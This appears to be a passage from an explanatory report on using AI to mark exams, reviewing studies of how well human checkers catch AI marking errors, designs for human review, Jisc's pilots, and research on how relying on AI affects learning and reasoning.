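Training may carry over from one exam to another better than test results do. When Habibullah and colleagues adapted models to one of their two exams, the models also became more accurate on the other. But both exams covered programming in related subjects, and the models still needed marked scripts, which English exam boards lack for new questions. To test an AI marker properly, a board would need senior examiners to mark a sample of real scripts each session before the AI marks counted, and to repeat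 the test whenever the provider changed the model.

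## Whether people who check AI output catch its errors

Rules that allow AI to propose marks usually rely on a person to correct its mistakes. NCFE's *Using AI with confidence*, for example, tells assessors to review every submission in full. These mistakes can be large. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models marked students' projects out of 100. Their average error, measured against teaching assistants' marks, ranged from 13.9 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 48.1 for GPT-6 Sol, and all seven were harsher than the assistants on average. Few studies have tested whether people who read such marks correct them.

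### Checking is not the same as marking

An examiner who marks an essay afresh has to read it, weigh its strengths and weaknesses, and settle on a mark. If she is checking an AI's mark instead, she asks whether that mark is wrong. She needs a reason to change it but not to leave it, so doing nothing counts as agreement.

Even a careful marker can approve a mark that differs from the one she would have given. Suppose she would have given an essay 75 but thinks anything from 69 to 80 is defensible. If the AI proposes 70, she can honestly approve it. Over a whole year group, the final marks would then keep the AI's tendencies, such as giving middling marks to good and bad essays alike, even if every marker had checked properly.

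A proposed mark can change what a marker thinks an essay deserves. This effect is called anchoring, and the proposed mark can come from any source, including a colleague. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It may lead a checker to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Unclear responsibility makes this worse. A lecturer may assume that the university tested the tool before buying it, while the university assumes that the lecturer will catch its mistakes. Williamson considers it essential to specify who is accountable for the final mark and exactly what the human in the loop has to do.

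In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) tested how far an automated number can shift a teacher's marks. They gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese-language course paper, with a report from a fictitious AI detector that put the "AI detection rate" at either 7% or 87%. Teachers who saw the higher figure gave the paper lower marks overall and for originality, language and logical structure. A teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote a paper might reasonably lower its mark for originality, but the logical structure was the same whichever figure the teacher saw.

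The experiment used one paper and two extreme figures. No group marked the paper without a report, so part of the difference in marks may come from the 7% figure raising them, not just the 87% figure lowering them. Only 16 of the teachers had used an AI or plagiarism detector of this kind before, and regular users might be harder to sway.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (*PNAS Nexus*, June 2026), in which they asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to correct a mark that was plainly wrong. They randomly assigned each teacher to one of four versions of the task. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10.

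In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version only one was right and the fair mark was 2. The researchers attributed the proposed mark either to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system. Teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured

fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|.

A teacher who left the 5 alone had a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it had a gap of 0.

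| | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient mark (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label than for a colleague's mark. That percentage is based on a difference of 0.30, adjusted for the teachers' subject, county, experience and other characteristics. Without the adjustment, the difference is 0.20, or about 14%.

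When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A test that combined both versions found that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

The label explains only part of the remaining error. Even when the mark came from a colleague, teachers on average left a large part of the three-point error uncorrected, although the list made the fair mark easy to work out. Anchoring could explain some of this, and some teachers may prefer not to mark in strict proportion to the number of right answers. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because nobody marked the exercise without a proposed mark.

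If the result for harsh marks holds in practice, it would disadvantage students whose work goes to a harsh AI marker. All seven models in the data-science study were harsh on average, so teachers would be slower to correct the models' most common errors than if the same marks had not come from an AI. Other AI markers have been too generous, but the experiment gives no clear evidence that an AI label makes those errors harder to correct.

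### Why teachers deferred, and what the experiment leaves out

After marking, the teachers rated the source of the proposed mark on its intent, ability, responsibility and fairness, and on how well they understood its reasons. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. For harsh marks, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares can add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap. The indirect effects through the other three ratings were not significant.

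For lenient marks, the pattern was reversed on all five ratings. Teachers rated the AI lower than a colleague, and these lower ratings were associated with stronger corrections, though the overall difference was not significant.

Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers leave a harsh AI mark unchanged when they see the AI as competent and accountable. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Teachers gave the ratings after they had marked, so they may partly have been justifying a decision they had already made. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, so teachers are unlikely to have deferred to the AI because they thought it more able. The difference in ratings was smaller for harsh marks, so harshness may at most have made the AI seem less incompetent.

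The label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It had little effect on the rest. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but a school that picked its keenest AI users as checkers might be picking those most likely to defer to AI.

The experiment is a limited guide for anyone writing a marking policy, because each teacher marked only one exercise and the AI was just a label, with no track record, explanation or confidence score. The list had also flagged every answer as right or wrong, so the experiment tested whether teachers would overrule a mark but hardly tested whether they could find an error, and real checking requires both. Tiredness and time pressure might make examiners rely on the AI more, but Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity could also prompt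 them to think for themselves.

The same researchers registered a follow-up experiment that would fill some of these gaps, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025). The target is 1,500 teachers, who would see no AI mark, an AI mark, or an AI mark with a short rationale. Some of the AI marks would be wrong. The registration lists no results yet.

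### Warnings about AI error

One possible remedy is to tell checkers that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this with an imaginary medical task. Participants classified tissue samples as diseased or healthy by whether they had more dark or light cells, while a simulated AI repeatedly made the same kind of mistake.

In the first experiment, with 175 students, telling people the AI was wrong 20% of the time did more to stop them following its bad advice than telling them it was right 80% of the time. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias helped. In the third, people with AI advice still made more errors than people without it, although the warning helped somewhat.

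The last result, that people did better alone, may not hold for harder tasks. Anyone could see which colour was most common, so advice from a faulty AI was of little use. An examiner who faces a long script in difficult handwriting might gain more from advice. But the experiments do show that wrong suggestions from an AI led people to make mistakes on an easy task.

Explanations of AI output have a poor record as a safeguard. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. This is a reason to doubt that the explanation an LLM gives with a mark will help the person checking it.

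Making checkers more suspicious could also introduce errors, because they can overrule correct output. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, medical teachers classified exam questions by the kind of thinking each requires. When the teachers disagreed with the AI, they were right only 29.4% of the time. Disagreements probably cluster on the hardest questions, so the teachers may have been right much more often overall. Still, a university cannot measure how many errors its staff catch just by counting how often they change AI marks.

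### Marking with and without AI suggestions

Two randomised trials have compared teaching assistants' work with and without AI suggestions, but both concerned feedback more than marks. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 assistants and 88 students on a machine-learning course where written feedback was optional. For a random selection of answers, the assistant saw an AI draft of feedback after grading and could use, edit or ignore it.

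The drafts raised the share of answers that received feedback by 10.8 percentage points, and students found the feedback about as useful as before. Assistants spent an average of 10.55 seconds longer on the feedback stage when they had a draft, partly because they wrote feedback they would otherwise have skipped. They graded each answer before they saw the draft, so the draft could not anchor the grade.

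*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a larger trial, with 354 students and 1,366 essays in an introductory economics course. Assistants either wrote feedback unaided or received AI suggestions that they could adopt, edit or dismiss. Students revised their essays better when assistants had received AI suggestions. The improvement was larger where assistants adopted more suggestions, but this is weaker evidence because assistants chose what to adopt and may have adopted more when the suggestions were good.

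Both trials suggest that AI help can be worth having when a person decides what to send. Neither shows how many bad suggestions the assistants let through. To find out, researchers would have to plant wrong suggestions and count how many got through.

### When thorough checking erases the saving

Two simple formulas connect the accuracy of checking with its cost:

remaining error = AI error rate × (1 − share caught)

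time saved = marking time − checking time.

Suppose an exam board has 10,000 scripts and an examiner needs 10 minutes to mark each one, or 1,667 hours in all. An AI gives seriously wrong marks to 10% of the scripts. The table shows the effect of checking every script with increasing care. All the numbers are invented.

| Check | Minutes per script | Share caught | Wrong marks left | Hours of checking | Hours saved |
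|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,667 |
| Glance at the script | 1 | 20% | 800 | 167 | 1,500 |
| Skim it | 4 | 50% | 500 | 667 | 1,000 |
| Read it in full | 9 | 80% | 200 | 1,500 | 167 |
| Read it in full and write down reasons | 11 | 90% | 100 | 1,833 | −167 |

A thorough check takes about as long as marking because both mostly involve reading the script. Whether a lighter check is good enough depends on how well examiners mark without AI. If they get 5% of scripts seriously wrong, skimming saves 1,000 hours and results in the same number of wrong marks as marking without AI. A glance saves more time but leaves 300 more students with a wrong mark.

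The first formula slightly overstates how well checkers perform because it leaves out the correct marks they change to incorrect ones. If examiners who read every script in full wrongly changed 2% of the 9,000 correct marks, they would add 180 errors to the 200 they had missed.

The share of AI marking errors that examiners catch is the hardest figure to find for a real exam. An exam board could measure it by adding deliberately wrong AI marks to examiners' work, much as boards already add answers with definitive marks. Until it does, the board will have little idea how many errors will remain, even if a person must approve every mark.

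### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

Checking would take much less work if software could pick out the answers that the AI had probably marked wrongly. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025) built a filter to do this in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*. They had the August 2025 version of GPT-5 mark the open-ended questions in 342 scripts from ETH Zurich, and compared its marks with those of teaching assistants.

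The filter uses item response theory, a statistical model of how students of different ability perform on different questions. A student with ability θ earns a given point with probability

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *b* is the difficulty of the point and *a* reflects how sharply it separates stronger students from weaker ones. If the AI gives a score *s* between 0 and 1, the risk of accepting it is |*s* − *p*|. When a student with a 90% chance of earning the point gets 0 from the AI, the risk is 0.9 and a person should look at the answer. A second setting sends people every item to which the AI gave almost no credit.

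| Setting | Items left for people | Agreement with assistants (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | None | 0.85 |
| Accept a risk of up to 0.3 | About 19% | 0.89 |
| Accept a risk of up to 0.2, and review items with almost no credit | About 70% | 0.95 |

R² is the share of the variation in one set of total marks that a straight-line fit to the other set explains. Kortemeyer and colleagues think the unfiltered marks are good enough for low-stakes feedback but not for high-stakes exams. At the strictest of these settings, they consider the marks ready for real use, but only for about 30% of the grading. If people marked the other 70% of the invented exam at their normal speed, they would need 1,167 hours and save 500, minus any time spent on scanning and setting up the system.

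In one case, a strong student made a sign error early in a problem. The assistant gave credit for later steps that followed correctly from it, but GPT-5 did not. The filter worked as intended and flagged GPT-5's score as surprisingly low. Under the looser setting, a weak student marked the same way would be less likely to get a second look, because the model would already have predicted a low score. A filter like this could therefore correct harsh marks more often for strong students than for weak ones.

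*Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends a simpler rule for high-stakes exams. Instructors accept the AI's decision when it gives full credit, and people grade mainly the partly correct or ambiguous answers. This protects students from harsh marking but lets undeserved credit through, which could be a serious weakness with some models. When Levine and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on handwritten mathematics, it gave undeserved credit 2.5 times as often as it withheld earned credit.

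Levine and colleagues had also hoped to find models or questions that consistently led to lenient or strict marking, which might have helped to flag doubtful scripts, but they found no consistent pattern. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), a study of calculus quizzes taken by nearly 800 students at the University of California, Irvine, reports a substantial cut in manual grading, but lists finding sound rules for triggering human review as an unsolved problem.

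Estimates of time saved can leave out the time needed to find the AI's errors. *Pensieve Grader* (2025), which presents an AI grading platform, estimates a saving of 40% to 80%. Its formula assumes that instructors spend no time on answers the AI graded correctly and with high confidence. They would check only the low-confidence answers and the roughly 5% of high-confidence ones that may be wrong, but they can't identify that 5% without checking the other high-confidence answers too.

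### Five designs compared

An exam board can also change who sees which mark, and when. The table compares five designs for marking the same 10,000 scripts. In the second design, examiners are assumed to spend two extra minutes per script on the AI's comments. In parallel marking, 10% of scripts are assumed to need a second examiner, who takes another 10 minutes.

| Design | Examiner hours | Main advantage | Main weakness |
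|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks first, a person signs off | 167 to 1,833, depending on the check | Flexible, and quick if the check is light | Anchoring and uncritical approval |
| A person marks first, AI checks | 2,000 | The examiner's first mark is independent | Slower than ordinary marking |
| Both mark in parallel, a second examiner settles large differences | 1,833 | Neither mark anchors the other | Misses errors that both make |
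| AI marks, people review uncertain cases | 317 to 1,167, if 19% to 70% need review | Puts effort where it seems most useful | Misses confident errors |
| AI marks, people monitor statistics and a sample of 500 | 83 | Cheapest | Leaves most individual errors in place |

Williamson sees "no efficiency gain" in AI marking if a human reviews every script. She also warns that reviewers may anchor on the AI's mark or accept it uncritically, and thinks disagreements should go to a second marker. The one benefit she sees is that exam boards and researchers could learn a lot from the data.

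Parallel marking avoids anchoring, as Williamson notes, but whoever settles a disagreement must be able to weigh the human mark against the AI one. If they can see which is which, automation bias could return. Hiding the source would be a simple precaution. The board would also have to check whether scripts by some groups of students get flagged more often, for example because of how they use language.

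Designs in which a person still marks every script take longer than ordinary marking by one examiner, so the case for them depends on whether they produce better marks. They take less time than having two people mark everything, which would take 3,333 hours. Ofqual (2026) sees promise in AI for quality assurance and for training markers, but considers it "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking.

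Having people review only uncertain cases may be unfair. Unless a question has an objectively right answer, people and AI will apply slightly different criteria, and Williamson points out that students' marks would then depend partly on whether a person reviewed their scripts. Dividing the work by assessment objective, with the AI marking spelling and a person marking the argument, would treat every script alike, but the exam board would have to make sure that the AI and the person did not reward the same quality twice.

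Statistical monitoring checks the exam as a whole. Experts might track how difficult each question appears to be, and examiners might re-mark a random sample without seeing the AI's marks. In the invented exam, a sample of 500 would contain about 50 seriously wrong marks. If the examiners recognised them all, the board could estimate the AI's error rate to within about 2.6 percentage points. The other 950 or so wrong marks would remain uncorrected.

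Examiners who check a sample of scripts might miss a rare fault. Suppose the AI misjudges an unusual but correct method that 20 students used. If each script has a 5% chance of being sampled, the chance that examiners see none of the 20 is about 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A board can use monitoring to judge whether to trust the system in general, but it would have to rely on appeals to deal with cases like these.

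Williamson leaves open whether such monitoring counts as human review of the marks. She cites Schneider and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that a person should verify automated scores even though this makes the system significantly less efficient. Others would have experts review only the statistics. For now, she sees the amount of human involvement needed for accountability as a key question for regulators.

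### Jisc's pilots

Colleges and universities have had the same difficulties in practice. Jisc, a non-profit body that supports digital technology in UK education, began a year-long pilot in 2025. Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI* reports that 38 institutions are taking part and that the specialist tools are Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic. According to Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’*, ten universities were trying Graide and five institutions were trying TeacherMatic. Another strand used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot.

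Jisc set few rules but required a person to retain oversight wherever AI marked work or gave feedback. Its *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) reports that this was harder than it sounds. AI feedback that looked like a complete evaluation influenced educators who should have been reviewing it critically, a problem described as "unintentional steering". There was also a risk that a teacher would skim the work and the feedback, then click "next".

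Jisc first attributed this to a lack of diligence but then found a better explanation. Teachers were using the tools to reduce their workload, so they had to trust the output to some extent. If they had checked every script and comment closely, they would have had little reason to use the tools.

Jisc favours dual marking as the remedy. The teacher reads the work and makes notes before seeing the AI's feedback, then gives the tool comments on both the work and the feedback so that it can write a second draft. The teacher concentrates on overall quality and anything that stands out, while the AI goes through the marking criteria and writes the detailed feedback.

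Dual marking should reduce anchoring on the AI's judgement, at least in the teacher's overall view of the work. It reduces anchoring less on individual criteria, because the AI still marks those first, and many mark schemes build the total from them. The time saved must come mostly from having less to write, since the teacher still has to read everything.

Jisc says that Graide compares each piece of work with earlier ones and suggests comments the same teacher made on similar work, without using an LLM. The teacher then checks that the suggestion fits. This check is easier because teachers know what they meant by their own comments, but the system could repeat a teacher's earlier mistakes.

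In Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026), Tom Moule, who works on AI at Jisc, suggested that AI marking tools might give students richer and faster feedback for the same effort, instead of saving staff time. The trials with teaching assistants fit this suggestion better than they fit the claim that the tools save time.

Jisc's findings come from community sessions, feedback forms and individual conversations. They describe ways oversight can fail but do not measure how often it does, or how much time dual marking takes. FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach* reports that participants found AI most effective and least risky in formative assessment, which helps students improve before a final mark. Students can still question a flawed comment on a draft before they receive that mark.

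## What reliance on AI does to reasoning

Checking an AI system's marks or reviews requires someone who could do the job without it, and relying on AI might leave fewer people who can. Psychologists call handing a mental task to a tool "cognitive offloading". People have long offloaded memory to notebooks and arithmetic to calculators, but an LLM can take over much of the reasoning as well.

Experiments on learning with AI seem to contradict each other. In one, pupils who had practised mathematics with a chatbot did worse in an exam than pupils who had practised without it. In another, physics students learned more from an AI tutor than from a well-taught class. The two experiments tested very different tools and compared them with very different alternatives.

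### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose a student writes a history essay with a chatbot. A researcher could mark the essay, which measures the quality of work done with AI. She could ask the student how hard he had to think, which measures effort. Or she could have him write another essay a week later without the chatbot, which measures what he can do on his own. Only this last test can show whether he has learned anything or lost a skill.

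People who perform better with AI don't always perform better without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports an experiment from October in which 111 people played a board game with an AI assistant and 100 played without one. In the assisted round, the AI group finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for the others. In later rounds without AI, the AI group had no reliable advantage. Within that group, people who scored higher with the assistant tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31), so assisted scores were a poor guide to how well people played on their own.

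An unaided test also needs a comparison group:

effect on learning = change in unaided score with AI − change in unaided score without AI.

Most experiments so far have measured reduced learning, while the worry about experienced assessors is mainly that they will lose skills they already have. If two groups start at 40 out of 100 and the group using AI reaches 50 while the other reaches 60, AI has reduced learning by 10 points, but neither group has lost skill. An examiner has lost skill if her marks were sound 80% of the time before she used AI and 70% of the time a year later, provided that colleagues who did not use AI held steady.

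### Less effort is not less ability

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), one of the most widely cited studies, surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) and collected 936 examples of how they used generative AI in their jobs. The workers reported making less effort to think critically. More of their thinking went into verifying information, fitting the AI's answers into their work and overseeing the task.

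These are self-reports, and people may report less effort because a task has become easier. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that such answers describe an experience and do not demonstrate a loss of skill. The shift towards verification still matters for marking, because an examiner's job changes in a similar way when AI proposes the marks.

*PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, reports that in Michael Gerlich's 2025 study of 666 people, those who used AI more did worse on critical thinking, and that the link was strongest among the young. But this is a correlation, and people who dislike thinking hard may be the most likely to turn to AI.

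The best-known brain study is a 2025 preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, while 54 people wrote essays. According to the summary in *PAUSE*, the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how far signals from different parts of the brain vary together. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt". The metaphor comes from software. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) explains that programmers have used "debt" since 1992 to describe shortcuts that save time now but cause trouble later.

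Nearly all of these findings concern effort. Someone who copies sentences from a chatbot has less to plan and remember, so one would expect weaker connectivity even if her abilities were intact. Only the last session, in which the ChatGPT users had to write without it, tested whether their abilities were intact. They were still less engaged, but only 18 people took part.

In *Comment on*, a published critique of the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) object to the small sample, the EEG analysis, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of transparency about the procedures. They also doubt that others could reproduce the analyses. These criticisms are serious. The study is at best a reason to run a larger one, and it does not show that using ChatGPT damages people's ability to write.

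### Worse exams after better practice

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with mathematics. This was the most important experiment on how well people perform once AI help is removed. *PNAS* published the results in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, and the 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

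Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each, a teacher went over a topic, pupils practised on set problems, and then they took a closed-book exam in which every question resembled one of the practice problems. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another also had a GPT-4 chatbot that behaved much like ChatGPT. The third had the same chatbot, but its instructions included the correct solution, the teachers' advice on common mistakes, and a direction to give hints without revealing the answer.

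The table shows scores out of 100. The score for each of the two chatbot groups is the average score of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of the chatbot.

| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. Because average exam scores were low, the 17% drop amounts to 5.4 marks out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 marks. The hint-giving version prevented most of this harm, and exam scores were almost the same as without AI. However, the large improvement in practice scores did not lead to any detectable improvement in the exam.

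The plain chatbot probably lowered pupils' exam scores because they relied on it and skipped the thinking that the practice was for. Bastani and colleagues also considered whether its wrong answers had misled pupils. When pupils asked it for the answer, as they most often did, it was right only 51% of the time. If wrong answers had caused the harm, scores should have fallen most on the exam questions whose practice versions the chatbot often got wrong. Scores did not fall significantly more where it made errors of logic, by far the most common kind, and there was only weak evidence that they did where it made arithmetic errors.

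The pupils with the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those with the hints thought they had done significantly better in the exam when they hadn't.

The exam came at the end of the same session, so the experiment shows how much pupils gained from one period of practice but not whether the difference lasted. It also used GPT-4, an old model that made many mistakes, and a current one would answer school mathematics far more reliably.

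### Giving up sooner

A more accurate model does not seem to remove the problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with GPT-5, a model from August 2025, which the researchers supplied with the correct solutions. They recruited 1,222 American adults online and analysed the results of 1,060. Participants worked through a series of problems with or without the AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem.

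| Experiment | People analysed | Correct without AI: AI group | Correct: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers removed people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by asking the AI. They excluded 41 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. When they repeated the experiment, they selected participants with an unaided test at the start. The gap shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, which is the safer estimate for fractions, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

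Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem ought to take, so working alone feels more tedious. That would explain why some participants gave up. But participants had little reason to persist, since they got the same pay whatever they answered and knew there was no penalty for mistakes. The control group had also just practised on the same sort of problem by themselves, while many AI users had not. The experiments show that about ten minutes of AI help can make people do worse straight afterwards, but they can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

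In the repeated fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They got 65% of the final problems right, while those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. This comparison can't show that asking for answers lowered scores, because people who choose to use AI differently probably differ in other ways too, even though the groups had similar scores on the starting test. For example, the people who had ignored the AI got 89% right, well above the control group, and having a chatbot but ignoring it is very unlikely to teach people more than not having one.

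The same difficulty affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (August 2026), a study of logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help went on to solve 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. This may be because weaker solvers asked for more help, so the researchers also modelled each person's initial ability.

### Programmers learning something new

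Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 professional programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. The researchers randomly gave half of them an assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which could write the whole solution on request. All 52 could search the web. Afterwards they took a quiz on Trio without AI.

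The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the available points, although the paper reports 17%. Each group had only 26 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the reported statistics imply a range of about 1 to 7 points. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, though, while four people without AI ran out of time.

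The largest gap was in debugging, the skill of finding and fixing mistakes in code. A typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while a typical AI user ran into only one. Shen and Tamkin think working through those errors was a large part of how the group without AI learned. Several of the errors came from misunderstanding concepts that the quiz tested.

By watching screen recordings, the researchers sorted the AI users into six patterns.

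| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
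| Kept asking AI to check or fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked for explanations did much better than people who only wanted working code. The groups are tiny and self-selected, so the table is useful for little more than forming hypotheses. It does suggest that AI can produce the first draft without preventing learning, since the two people with the highest average had the assistant write the code first and then questioned it about what it had written. Those who kept sending their code back for checking had the lowest average and were also the slowest.

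More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' coding experience, although Anthropic, which supported the research and sells AI coding tools, describes them as "mostly junior". The AI users scored lower at every level of experience, so general skill apparently did not protect people who were learning something new.

In the pilot studies, about 35% of the people told to work without AI on one recruitment platform used it anyway, and around 25% still did so after an explicit warning. The main study used a different platform and screen recordings. Other online experiments may have the same problem. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use outside help, but some may have done so anyway, and it is hard to say in which direction that would have distorted the results.

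### Trials in which students learned more

Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), a trial by Kestin and colleagues at Harvard, compared an AI tutor with active learning, in which students solve problems in class with feedback from the lecturer. This is a more demanding comparison than a passive lecture. The preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, reports that 194 students took part. Two groups each took two physics lessons, one with the tutor and one in class, and they learned more with the tutor.

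KQED, a public broadcaster, reports that Kestin gave the tutor the same activities that students did in class and the feedback notes he had prepared for them. He also instructed it to encourage students to think and try a problem before it revealed the answer. The result shows what AI can do when an experienced teacher has planned the lesson around it, but it is weaker evidence about students who use ChatGPT on their own. The trial also covered only two lessons, and some of the gain might come from students working at their own pace, which the class did not allow.

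In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay under supervision. Only some could use off-the-shelf generative AI. All of them then took a test without AI, and another test a week later.

Students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the first test, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 61st percentile if scores follow a bell curve. The advantage remained a week later. Their essays were hardly better while they had access to AI, but were better in style and relevance a week later, when everyone wrote unaided. This doesn't show that they argued better, but one would expect the opposite result if AI had weakened their writing.

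In an earlier version of their paper, from March, Contractor and Reyes attribute part of the learning to AI users spending less time writing and more time looking for information. They also report that independent graders preferred the essays students wrote with AI. The July version gives this preference less emphasis, so the finding about essays seems less settled than the one about test scores.

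An older study had similar results. In 2024, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reported an experiment with 274 people who practised mathematics. Those who got ChatGPT's hints improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. Human tutors' hints led to smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The title slightly overstates this result, because failing to find a significant difference does not show that the two methods are equally good.

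### What decides whether AI helps

The best evidence comes from comparing chatbots that give answers with chatbots that give hints. In the Turkish school, researchers randomly assigned chatbots to classes, and only the one that readily gave answers reduced exam scores. The hint-giving version also had the correct solutions, which could partly explain the difference. But GPT-5 had the correct solutions in Liu and colleagues' experiments and people still did worse afterwards, so accuracy alone does not seem to prevent the harm. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review by a company that sells such tools, also warns that general-purpose chatbots can hold back higher-order thinking when students use them to bypass the struggle of learning.

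It probably also matters whether the person or the AI tries first. The Harvard tutor urged students to attempt a problem before it gave the answer, and the programmers who fixed their own errors learned more than those who had the assistant fix them. Someone who has tried and failed knows which step she is missing, so she can compare the answer with her own attempt. However, none of these trials varied only the order. The two programmers who had AI write the code first still scored 86%, which suggests that a person can also do the thinking afterwards.

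The evidence on prior knowledge is the weakest. In the March version of their study, Contractor and Reyes found that the gains were concentrated among students in the middle of the range, possibly because a student who knows almost nothing can't ask good questions or spot a bad answer, while a very strong one has little left to gain. But the Turkish experiment found little or no evidence of the differences between pupils that the researchers had predicted, and the programmers' results did not depend much on experience. In Turkey, weak pupils gained the most from AI during practice, which narrowed the gap between them and strong pupils, but the gap did not narrow in the exam.

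The effect of AI also depends on what help students have without it. A student with no help may get stuck and learn nothing, so almost any hint is an improvement. The Turkish pupils without AI had just heard a teacher explain the topic and still had their textbooks, so the chatbot could add less. For Contractor and Reyes's students, the topic was new and AI gave them a quicker way to find things out.

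The quality of the model may matter less than these differences. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, or between short and long interventions. This does not prove that there is no difference, and both models are old. Students who want answers could learn less with better models, because the answers are more often worth copying. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents, which can complete a whole coding task by themselves, to reduce learning further, since people need not even work out what to ask. Their experiment did not test agents.

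### Whether the effects last

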